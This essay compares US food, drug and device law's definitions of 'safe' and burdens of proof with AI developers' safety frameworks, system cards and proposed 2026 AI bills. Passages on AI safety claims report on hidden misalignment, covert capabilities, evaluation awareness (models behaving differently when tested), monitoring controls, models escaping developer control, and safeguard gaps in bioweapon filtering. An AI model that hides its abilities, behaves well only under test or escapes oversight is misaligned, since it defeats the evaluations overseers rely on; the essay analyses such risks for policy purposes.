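# What Food, Drug and Device Law Mean by Safe, and What AI Safety Claims Could Borrow

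## What food, drug and device law mean by safe

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food, medicines and medical devices, defines a food additive as safe if there is a "reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that it does no harm under the intended conditions of use. In the same definition (*§ 170.3 Definitions*, Code of Federal Regulations), the FDA acknowledges that current science cannot establish with complete certainty that the use of any substance is absolutely harmless.

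The definitions of "safe" for drugs and medical devices differ substantially from the one for food. All three are based on the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, as amended. Under each, someone has to make a yes-or-no decision about a product using evidence that is never fully conclusive. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models face a similar problem when they call a model safe, and these laws are among the older attempts to define the word in terms an outsider can check.

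The food definition limits scientists' discretion by requiring them to consider how much of the substance people will probably eat, and its cumulative effect in the diet alongside chemically or pharmacologically related substances. An additive that is harmless in one product might therefore still fail because people already eat a lot of related substances in other foods. Scientists must also apply safety factors, the numbers by which toxicologists divide a harmless test dose to allow for what the test could not show. Benefit was deliberately left off the list. Suydam (1995), in *Statement on the Regulation of Food Additives*, told a House subcommittee on the FDA's behalf that additives, even artificial sweeteners, offer no direct benefit that would justify exposing consumers to risk.

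A well-known statement of the safety standard for drugs comes from *United States v. Rutherford*, a case about Laetrile, which the FDA had never approved. Terminally ill cancer patients sued in 1975 to obtain the drug, and a federal appeals court sided with them, reasoning that "safe" and "effective" have no reasonable application to people who will die of cancer whatever anyone does. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Thurgood Marshall (1979) wrote that few if any drugs are completely safe in the sense that everyone could take them in all circumstances without risk. The head of the FDA therefore generally considers a drug safe when the expected therapeutic gain justifies the risk. A drug is unsafe for anyone, including the dying, if its potential for causing death or injury "is not offset by the possibility of therapeutic benefit".

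Marshall also pointed out that the appeals court had allowed Laetrile only by intravenous injection under a doctor's supervision, a restriction that makes little sense if safety means nothing for terminally ill patients. A drug that does no chemical harm can still be dangerous, because a patient who takes it in place of a treatment that works may lose the chance to recover. Doctors often can tell only in retrospect which cancer patients were terminal.

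The device definition resembles the drug one but is more detailed. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Classification Procedures*, there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that, for its intended uses and with adequate directions and warnings, the probable benefits to health outweigh any probable risks. The evidence must also demonstrate the absence of "unreasonable risk of illness or injury". Valid scientific evidence ranges from well-controlled investigations to well-documented case histories and reports of significant human experience with a marketed device. Isolated case reports, random experience and unsubstantiated opinions do not count towards showing that a device is safe, but the FDA may use them to identify a device whose safety is questionable.

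The food standard allows some doubt about whether a substance is harmful, but not harm that the evidence has established at the intended use. The drug and device standards allow both. For example, a cancer drug that makes most patients' hair fall out can be legally safe, but a food colour that did the same to one in a thousand people who ate it could not be, however much people liked it.

### Where the wording came from

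The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 had little need of such definitions, because it did not require sellers to show anything before a sale. It prohibited interstate trade in adulterated and misbranded food and drugs. Officials who suspected an added ingredient had to act after the sale, and, as the National Academies describe it, the government carried the burden of proving "a reasonable possibility of injury". In 1914 the Supreme Court ruled on flour that contained nitrite residues from bleaching. According to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*, the Court held that the government had to connect the additive with harm, and that the mere presence of such an ingredient did not make a food illegal.

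The gap in drug law allowed a mass poisoning in 1937. The S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that patients had been taking safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, recounts that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company then sent out 633 shipments of Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than 100 people died, many of them children. (The FDA counts 107 deaths; a history of the episode, *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage*, counts 105.) Selling an untested poison as medicine broke no law. The FDA could seize the stock only because the word "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and this one contained no alcohol; the agency would have had no charge to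 bring if Massengill had called it a "solution".

Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, asked Congress for a law under which all medicines would be "safe to use under the directions for use". Like the later standards, that phrase ties safety to a person who is following instructions. Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938. From then on, according to *Part II* of the FDA's official history, a manufacturer had to prove a new drug safe before selling it.

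Twenty years later, the U.S. Congress passed the *Food Additives Amendment of 1958*, which applied the same idea to substances in food. The amendment's definition of "safe" is only that the word "has reference to the health of man or animal". The reasonable-certainty test comes from the legislative history, which Suydam quoted in testimony. Congress wanted proof of a reasonable certainty that no harm would result from the proposed use, and accepted that it could not demand "proof beyond any possible doubt". The FDA's current rule keeps that idea and adds that the certainty must be that of competent scientists.

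Until 1962 the drug statute required proof of safety alone. Then thalidomide, a sedative the FDA had never approved, caused birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, and Congress responded with amendments that, according to the FDA's *Part III*, also made efficacy a condition of sale. This matters to the meaning of "safe" in *Rutherford* because an agency cannot weigh a drug's benefit against its risk unless somebody has shown the benefit. Marshall noted that the FDA considered effectiveness in this way for drugs against life-threatening diseases even before the amendments.

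Devices came last, in 1976. Tarver (2026), in *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments*, traces the law to a government committee that recommended three regulatory classes, and to alarm about the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive. In the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, Congress directed the FDA to weigh any probable benefit to health against any probable risk of injury or illness. The FDA was already doing much the same for drugs as a matter of agency practice, which the Supreme Court endorsed in *Rutherford* in 1979.

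### The parts the three standards share

Each standard specifies a use, a population, who must prove safety, and how much uncertainty is allowed. If any of these is missing, it is hard to say what evidence would disprove the safety claim.

The stated use is called the conditions of use, meaning the uses, amounts and users for which the FDA judges a product safe. Under a rule the U.S. Congress set in 1958, a food additive counts as unsafe for any particular use until a regulation or an exemption covers that use. The regulation can name the foods, cap the quantity and prescribe how manufacturers add it. If the FDA has cleared a preservative only for bread, up to a stated maximum, the same preservative is legally unsafe in a soft drink, or in bread at double the maximum, even if nobody has any evidence that either would hurt anyone. Where safety requires a cap, the FDA may not set it higher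 than the additive reasonably needs to do its technical job. For devices, the Code of Federal Regulations counts conditions of use that a manufacturer suggests in advertising as well as those on the label, so an advertised use counts even if the label omits it.

Someone must also bear the burden of proof, which means the duty to produce the evidence and the risk of losing if it is missing or inconclusive. If the only feeding study of a new flour bleach gave an unclear result, the flour would stay on sale under the 1914 ruling, because the government had not shown harm. The same result would keep the bleach off the market under the 1958 amendment, because the data would not establish safety. Drug applicants also bear this burden, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) makes each device manufacturer and importer responsible for providing adequate evidence.

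The third part is the reference population, the people for whom the product must be safe or against whom its results are compared. For an additive, it is practically everybody. Suydam listed pregnant women, children and the elderly, and added that healthy people may eat an additive for a lifetime. For a device, it is "the persons for whose use the device is represented or intended", in the words of the U.S. Code. For a drug, it is in practice the patients whom the label describes. Thalidomide shows why the choice of population matters. It was a sleeping pill for adults that caused birth defects in children whom some of those adults were carrying, so it might well have passed an assessment that covered only the people who took it.

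The last element is the allowance for uncertainty. The food and device rules express much of it through the word "reasonable", which can fairly be called vague, though the law makes it more precise in places. Food toxicologists divide the dose that did no harm in animals by a fixed number, customarily a hundred, to set the dose that people may eat. Device law allows less uncertainty when the stakes are higher. If the FDA has too little information to tell whether its ordinary controls are enough, the U.S. Code still puts a device in the lightest class, provided that it does not support life, is not substantially important to preventing impairment of health, and presents no potential unreasonable risk. If the device does support life, and the FDA also cannot tell whether special controls would be enough, the device goes into the strictest class, which requires approval before sale. The FDA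 can therefore be equally unsure about a simple hand-held instrument and a pacemaker, yet put the instrument in the lightest class and the pacemaker in the strictest.

The Delaney clause, a proviso in the 1958 amendment, leaves almost no allowance for cancer risk. It forbids the FDA to deem any additive safe if it induces cancer in people or animals. Once appropriate tests have found this effect, the FDA cannot deem the additive safe even if the dose in the actual food is low.

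European Union law uses the same elements in different words. Its 2008 food additives regulation allows an additive only if, on the available scientific evidence, it poses no safety concern to consumers at the proposed level of use. The additive must also meet a reasonable technological need and have some advantage for the consumer. These are separate requirements, so a benefit cannot excuse a risk. The 2017 medical device regulation requires that any risks be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, and compatible with a high level of protection of health and safety. It also refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the American definition does not, so a risk that was acceptable when every device carried it may stop being acceptable once a better design exists.

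### A finding of safety and a prediction

Under all these standards, a finding of safety means that the evidence available on a certain date meets the standard for particular uses and particular people. It is not a prediction that the product will never harm anyone, however they use it. Suydam put the number of American consumers at 280 million. If an additive harmed one person in a million, it would harm 280 of them, and no feeding study of practicable size would be likely to detect the harm. The scientists who had been reasonably certain that the additive was harmless would have been wrong, but they could still have applied the standard correctly. With a drug, there may have been no mistake at all, since regulators may have expected the injuries and judged that the drug's benefits outweighed them.

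A finding of safety can therefore lapse even if no one has been harmed. Saccharin was on the FDA's original list of substances generally recognized as safe (GRAS), a status that exempts a food substance from approval as an additive. The FDA took it off the list in 1971, pending new scientific study, because it no longer thought the evidence was good enough to keep it there.

A product can also fail the standard and be harmless. The statute that Marshall quoted requires the FDA to refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe, if they do not show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to decide. Laetrile failed for lack of evidence, since the FDA had found no adequate, well-controlled studies of its safety or effectiveness. The Court ruled against the patients but expressly declined to give an opinion on whether the drug might one day prove safe and effective.

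## What AI developers claim when they call a model safe

AI developers rarely state outright that a model is safe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and publish reports on the tests they ran, usually called system cards or model cards. These reports make narrower claims, each about a particular danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Most of the claims refer to a level of ability or risk that the developer defined in its own safety framework. This framework is the developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a test is positive.

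### How a safety framework works

A developer first chooses which dangers to cover and sets a capability threshold for each, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known kind of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind. OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical, and Google DeepMind calls its own "critical capability levels". According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company recently added lower levels that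 prompt a proportionate assessment earlier.

The developer then tests the model. A model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it, so Anthropic runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. If the results reach a threshold, or are too close to it to rule that out, the developer adds protections. These include classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), limits on who may use the model, and security against theft. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

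Senior staff then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make this decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company that makes the claim therefore also decides whether the evidence supports it.

The company can also rewrite the framework. Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry because, it argues, a careful developer that pauses alone may leave the least careful ones to set the pace. It may still choose to wait, as it did in November 2026, when it delayed its next frontier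 model to strengthen safeguards against hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

### Five kinds of claim

The simplest claim is that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively. In it, Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold", citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

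Some of the evidence counted against this conclusion. In one exercise, five teams of biologists and AI specialists used the model to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three did not, and graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Five teams are too few to settle much, but it is unclear what result would have shown that the model had passed the threshold. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the next version also fell short of CB-2, but asked what higher score would have changed the decision.

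Google DeepMind has made a similar claim, but with an intermediate threshold. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that the model reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

Denials of this sort become harder to make as models improve. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it acknowledged that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Developers in this position often say that they cannot exclude the ability and will apply the safeguards anyway. After one set of tests, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Anthropic treats its recent models "conservatively" as having CB-1 capabilities. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic considered any score above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored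 0.81 and 0.87. On a set of virology questions, it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.22. Anthropic concluded only that the model may cross CB-1. Hardly any result could refute a statement this cautious. Under this approach, as in food law, doubt counts against the developer, though missing evidence leads to safeguards rather than a ban.

A developer that accepts that safeguards are necessary must then claim that they are good enough. OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the first to do so, and delayed parts of its development and release. It then concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". But safeguards can be absent or switched off in some places where people use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in filtering from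 May 2025 to April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. A claim that the filters were on would have been false for those chats, even if it was true for the public product.

Anthropic also rates the risk that remains after safeguards. It calls the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "low, but still not negligible". In August 2026 it raised its risk rating for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from very low to low because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

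Outsiders have found such ratings hard to verify. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its February argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk from that July's models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

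That threshold is unusually precise. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as 3. Anthropic still placed its November model below the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. Having a numerical threshold was not enough to resolve the dispute, because nobody had specified what should happen when the estimate falls just below the threshold but its range extends well above it.

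The remaining kind of claim is that a model adds little to existing risks. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 "does not exceed Mythos 5's CB-relevant risk", and OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its own GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can also compare its model with those of competitors, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. If every developer did this, each could truthfully report a small addition while the total risk grew. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem by committing the company to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. Its board and the Trust must also explicitly approve any risk report in which the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision to proceed.

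### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers use safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. The writer states the main claim and the setting, then divides the claim into smaller ones that would together make it true, and attaches evidence to each. A reviewer looks for weak or missing steps in the argument. Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case. According to ConductAtlas, the case must show that severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must approve it before general release.

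The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without anyone noticing. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment existed. Four further claims support the one about severe hidden misalignment, drawing on experience with earlier models, the training process and test results. The report also claims that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

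This arrangement lets a reader see what a new finding affects. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had somewhat stronger covert abilities than its predecessors. That weakens the first claim, so the others have to support more of the conclusion, and Anthropic argued that they could. However, separate claims may depend on the same evidence. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, may be more common than Anthropic believes. If so, good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence for several of the claims.

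### What the law requires developers to state

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and GovAI describes them as a foundation for the laws that followed. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also state its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It does not specify where developers must set thresholds or how much risk is acceptable.

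New York's RAISE Act came close to setting such a limit. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a phrase much like the one in the American definition of a safe medical device. Amendments removed that prohibition and made the act similar to California's. From January 2027, the amended law requires developers to publish a framework and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

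The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a fuller argument. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. Before placing a model that poses systemic risk on the market, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why those risks are acceptable and what safety margins it has allowed. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Of the three regimes, this one comes closest to requiring developers to state what would prove them wrong. The public may see only a summary of the report.

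### A sample claim and its missing parts

The claim "this model gives novices no meaningful help towards a biological weapon" would be loose, and real claims can be nearly as loose. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the model's uplift of people who could not otherwise develop such weapons as "limited", and added that it was uncertain. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it.

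The sample claim doesn't state its conditions of use. "This model" might mean the public product with every safeguard running, or the same model with its classifiers off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that refusals varied widely between configurations. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, asked several configurations of the model for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. An early version without the outer layer of classifiers rarely refused, while the versions with full production safeguards always did. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that also refused every time. "Novices" is also undefined, and could mean school leavers or biology graduates who have never worked in a laboratory.

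The claim also leaves out a comparison group. The same novices might otherwise have had a textbook, a search engine or a rival's model. For CB-2, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. This keeps the baseline from rising each year. If a developer compared its model with last month's best competitor, it could report no uplift even if both models helped novices a great deal.

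The claim of "no meaningful help" also specifies neither how much help would be meaningful nor an error rate. Suppose 100 novices attempt a harmless laboratory exercise with web search alone, and 4 succeed. Another 100 also have the model, and 6 succeed. The success rate is two percentage points higher with the model, a relative increase of 50%, but without a stated margin we can't tell whether that is meaningful. The difference is also uncertain. With groups of this size, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly four points worse to eight points better, so the model might have been useless or might have tripled the success rate.

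A testable version of the claim might be that, with its release safeguards running, the model raises the share of untrained biology graduates who complete a stated set of tasks by less than five percentage points over web search alone, at 95% confidence. The invented trial would not support that claim, because its interval reaches eight points, but it would not refute it either, because the whole interval does not lie above five. The developer would have to decide before the trial what it will do if the result neither supports nor refutes the claim. The trial would not settle whether five points is tolerable for a weapon that could kill thousands, or whether the exercise resembles the real task closely enough, but a claim this specific would at least let people argue about both.

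### How drug labels handle the same problem

The FDA is reluctant to let a drug's label state or imply that a safety problem does not exist. Under its labelling rules, a company normally needs adequate and well-controlled studies to claim that its drug has fewer or milder side effects than another. The makers of Celebrex, an arthritis drug, tried to get the standard warning about stomach bleeding relaxed after a trial in about 8,000 patients. The trial had not shown that Celebrex caused significantly fewer serious ulcer complications than the older drugs. In 2002 the FDA added the results to the label but kept the warning.

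When a test finds no harm, a drug label typically describes the test. It may state that rats given a specified multiple of the human dose for two years developed no excess tumours, without saying that the drug does not cause cancer in people. Anthropic does something similar when it reports that no expert in its tests has yet scored a model at the level of a "world-leading expert" for help with weapons. The scoring scale is public and runs from 0 to 4, so another panel could use it to score the same model and publish a 4.

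## Who must prove what before a product is released

A test can end without an answer, as the invented trial of 200 novices did, and someone must still decide whether to release the product. The burden of proof decides in advance which side loses when that happens. It matters most when the evidence is unclear, because clear evidence that a product is safe or dangerous will usually lead to the same result whoever bears the burden.

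### An example with numbers

Suppose that releasing an AI model would bring society 5 units of benefit, and that a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. If the release has a chance *p* of causing the disaster, its expected value is 5 − 1,000*p*, so society gains on average if *p* is below 0.5% and loses if it is higher.

Suppose the best available tests show only that *p* lies between 0.1% and 5%. At 0.1%, the expected loss from disaster is 1, and the release is worth 4 overall. At 5%, the expected loss is 50, and the release is worth −45. If the law lets the developer go ahead unless the government shows that *p* exceeds 0.5%, the model will go on sale, because the government can't rule out 0.1%. If the developer instead has to show that *p* is below 0.5%, the model will stay off the market with the same test results and the same stakes, because the developer can't rule out 5%.

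Averaging over the range doesn't settle whether to release the model, because the result depends on the weights somebody chooses. A person who considers 0.1% and 5% equally likely gets an average chance of 2.55%, at which the release loses 20.5. A person who is 95% confident in the lower figure gets an average chance of about 0.35% and would release the model. The decision changes at a confidence of about 92%. Competent people could easily fall on either side of that threshold, and by assumption the tests don't show who is right.

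In the example, wrongly blocking the model loses at most 4, while wrongly releasing it loses up to 45, so a legislature that accepted these figures would probably put the burden of proof on the developer. If the release were worth 60, it would be justified even at a 5% chance of disaster, and it would not matter who had the burden. Legislators who assign a burden of proof are partly guessing which mistake will be worse across a whole class of products.

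The burden of proof also affects how long the uncertainty lasts. A company that may sell until someone proves its product dangerous has little commercial reason to fund a study that could narrow the range, since the results might lead to the product's removal from the market. If the company can't sell until the whole range lies below 0.5%, it has a strong commercial reason to fund that study.

### How food, drug and supplement law set the default

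Since 1958, American food law has generally kept an added substance off the market when evidence about its safety is missing. Before then, such a substance could stay on sale.

Under the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug manufacturer had to submit its safety tests, and the FDA could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate. Inconclusive evidence therefore counted against the manufacturer. But if the FDA did nothing, the application took effect on the sixtieth day, so inaction favored the manufacturer. The agency could postpone that date, but not beyond 180 days after filing. A law therefore needs to specify what happens when the agency does not act, as well as when the evidence is inconclusive.

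The thalidomide case showed how much could depend on whether the FDA objected in time. Richardson-Merrell, an American company, applied to sell the drug in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, repeatedly judged it incomplete. Each time, the company had to resubmit, which restarted the sixty-day review period. By the time the company withdrew the application in 1962, doctors abroad had connected the drug with birth defects. A less stubborn reviewer, or one with too many other applications, could have allowed thalidomide onto the American market by failing to respond within the sixty days.

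In 1962, Congress required manufacturers to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it. The statute still gives the agency 180 days to act on an application, but a missed deadline no longer allows the manufacturer to sell the drug.

Congress still uses the 1938 arrangement for products it expects to be less dangerous. Since 1997, a company has been able to notify the FDA of a new chemical for food packaging and start selling it after 120 days unless the agency objects. The company must still supply evidence that the chemical is safe.

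Dietary supplements, such as vitamins and herbal pills, have the most permissive rule. Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, supplements need no approval before sale. A company that uses an ingredient new to the market since October 1994 must generally send the FDA its evidence of safety 75 days before selling the product, but it can then sell without a reply. To remove a supplement as unsafe, the government must ordinarily show that it presents a "significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people use it as the label suggests. The government bears the burden of proof on each element of the case.

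Ephedra, a herbal stimulant that people took to lose weight, became the main test of this rule. The FDA proposed limiting the dose in 1997, after reports of heart attacks and strokes. Congress's auditors found that the evidence for the proposed limits was weak, and the agency withdrew them in 2000. It banned ephedra supplements in 2004, after receiving reports of more than 100 deaths. A manufacturer sued, and in 2005 a federal judge in Utah ruled that the FDA had not proved that low doses were dangerous. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2006.

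Reports of deaths among ephedra users do not prove that ephedra caused them, since some users of any popular product will die soon after taking it. With the cause uncertain, it mattered who had the burden of proof. If ephedra had been a new food additive, its makers would have had to resolve the doubt about low doses before selling it. Because it was a supplement, it stayed on sale while the government tried to resolve that doubt.

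### Where the AI bills of 2026 fall

The bills that American politicians and companies proposed in 2026 range from something like the supplement rule to something like modern drug approval. None has become law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Anthropic's draft is the closest to the supplement rule. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe that met the threshold in California's SB 53, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the government would have to show this to a court.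 In the numerical example, the model would almost certainly go on sale, because the government could not rule out that the chance of disaster was 0.1%, which would be hard to call imminent.

The draft does impose duties before that point. *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (New Vision, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who described requirements to test the most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Requiring a court's agreement also protects developers from an official who wants to block a model for reasons unrelated to safety. But a burden of proof includes both a duty to produce evidence and the risk of losing if that evidence is inconclusive, and the draft places only the duty on developers. The journalist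 Shakeel Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also lets a developer release a model without permission. The developer must publish a report on the model's abilities, uses and risks by the time of release. The largest developers must also hire independent evaluators to assess whether safeguards are good enough for the benefits to outweigh the catastrophic risk. To stop a model in an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce must find that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer can then ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must demonstrate that "adequate evidence supports the order".

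This sounds like the supplement rule, but the order takes effect first. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without waiting for a technical assessment, and it binds the developer as soon as the developer receives it. It lapses after 45 days at the latest. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time. Doubt can therefore keep a model off the market for a few weeks, but after that the Secretary needs a proper finding. (Supplement law has a similar exception. The health secretary can declare a supplement an imminent hazard at once, but must promptly begin a proceeding to confirm or withdraw the declaration.)

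The Secretary's burden is also lighter than it appears. The Secretary decides the outcome of the hearing, or designates the officer who conducts it, and a court may set aside a final order only on limited grounds, such as that it is arbitrary or unlawful. The Secretary also doesn't have to prove that a disaster will happen, because the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, without attaching a probability. In the numerical example, the Secretary could win on the existing evidence if a 0.1% chance of more than 50 deaths is material, but would lose if only a chance above 1% is. The weight of the burden is therefore hard to judge until someone specifies how likely a disaster must be for the risk to count as material.

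Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two newer bills and finds it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in force. The July version would have overridden state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

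The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them. One of its sponsors, the Republican Celeste Maloy, put the burden on developers, saying they "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that models would have to meet government standards and that the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. An inconclusive test keeps a model off the market if the model must pass before release, but may let it through if the Secretary must decide to block it. Most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the power to issue emergency orders would come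 almost immediately.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, has the clearest default. An advanced model would stay off the market until its developer satisfied the approver, just as new drugs have needed approval before sale since 1962. The government would rely on independent verification organisations to evaluate models, whereas under the SAFE draft it would test them itself.

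### The administration's present practice

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The review is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). On paper, this is weaker than the 1938 drug law, which let the FDA refuse an application within sixty days.

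Officials have rejected the comparison with drug approval. In July, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, said the administration would not require formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). In August, the White House finalised a framework for the voluntary tests but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Tucker wrote in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI even while many of its details stay confidential.

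By December, the practice may have become stricter than the order. Hashim and colleagues write that requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Even if the order allows a release, a company may well hesitate to go ahead over the objections of a government that could cause it trouble in other ways. But as long as the testing framework is secret, outsiders can't tell what evidence would satisfy the reviewers, or whether an inconclusive result would delay release. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same objection applies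 to an unpublished government review, because the public can't check it and has to trust the reviewers.

A review with a time limit also depends on how fast the agency can work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a blueprint that would let developers release a model if the government's evaluation was late. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would do the evaluation. The Institute concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The 1938 Act's time limit posed the same problem in the thalidomide review, except that Kelsey could restart the review period.

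Deadlines still put some pressure on regulators when a product requires approval. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees in return for targets on how quickly it reviews applications. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, including withdrawals and severe new warnings, than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed the analysis. If the analysis is right, a deadline can lead to hurried approvals even when the law no longer treats the FDA's silence as approval.

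### The case for an "FDA for AI"

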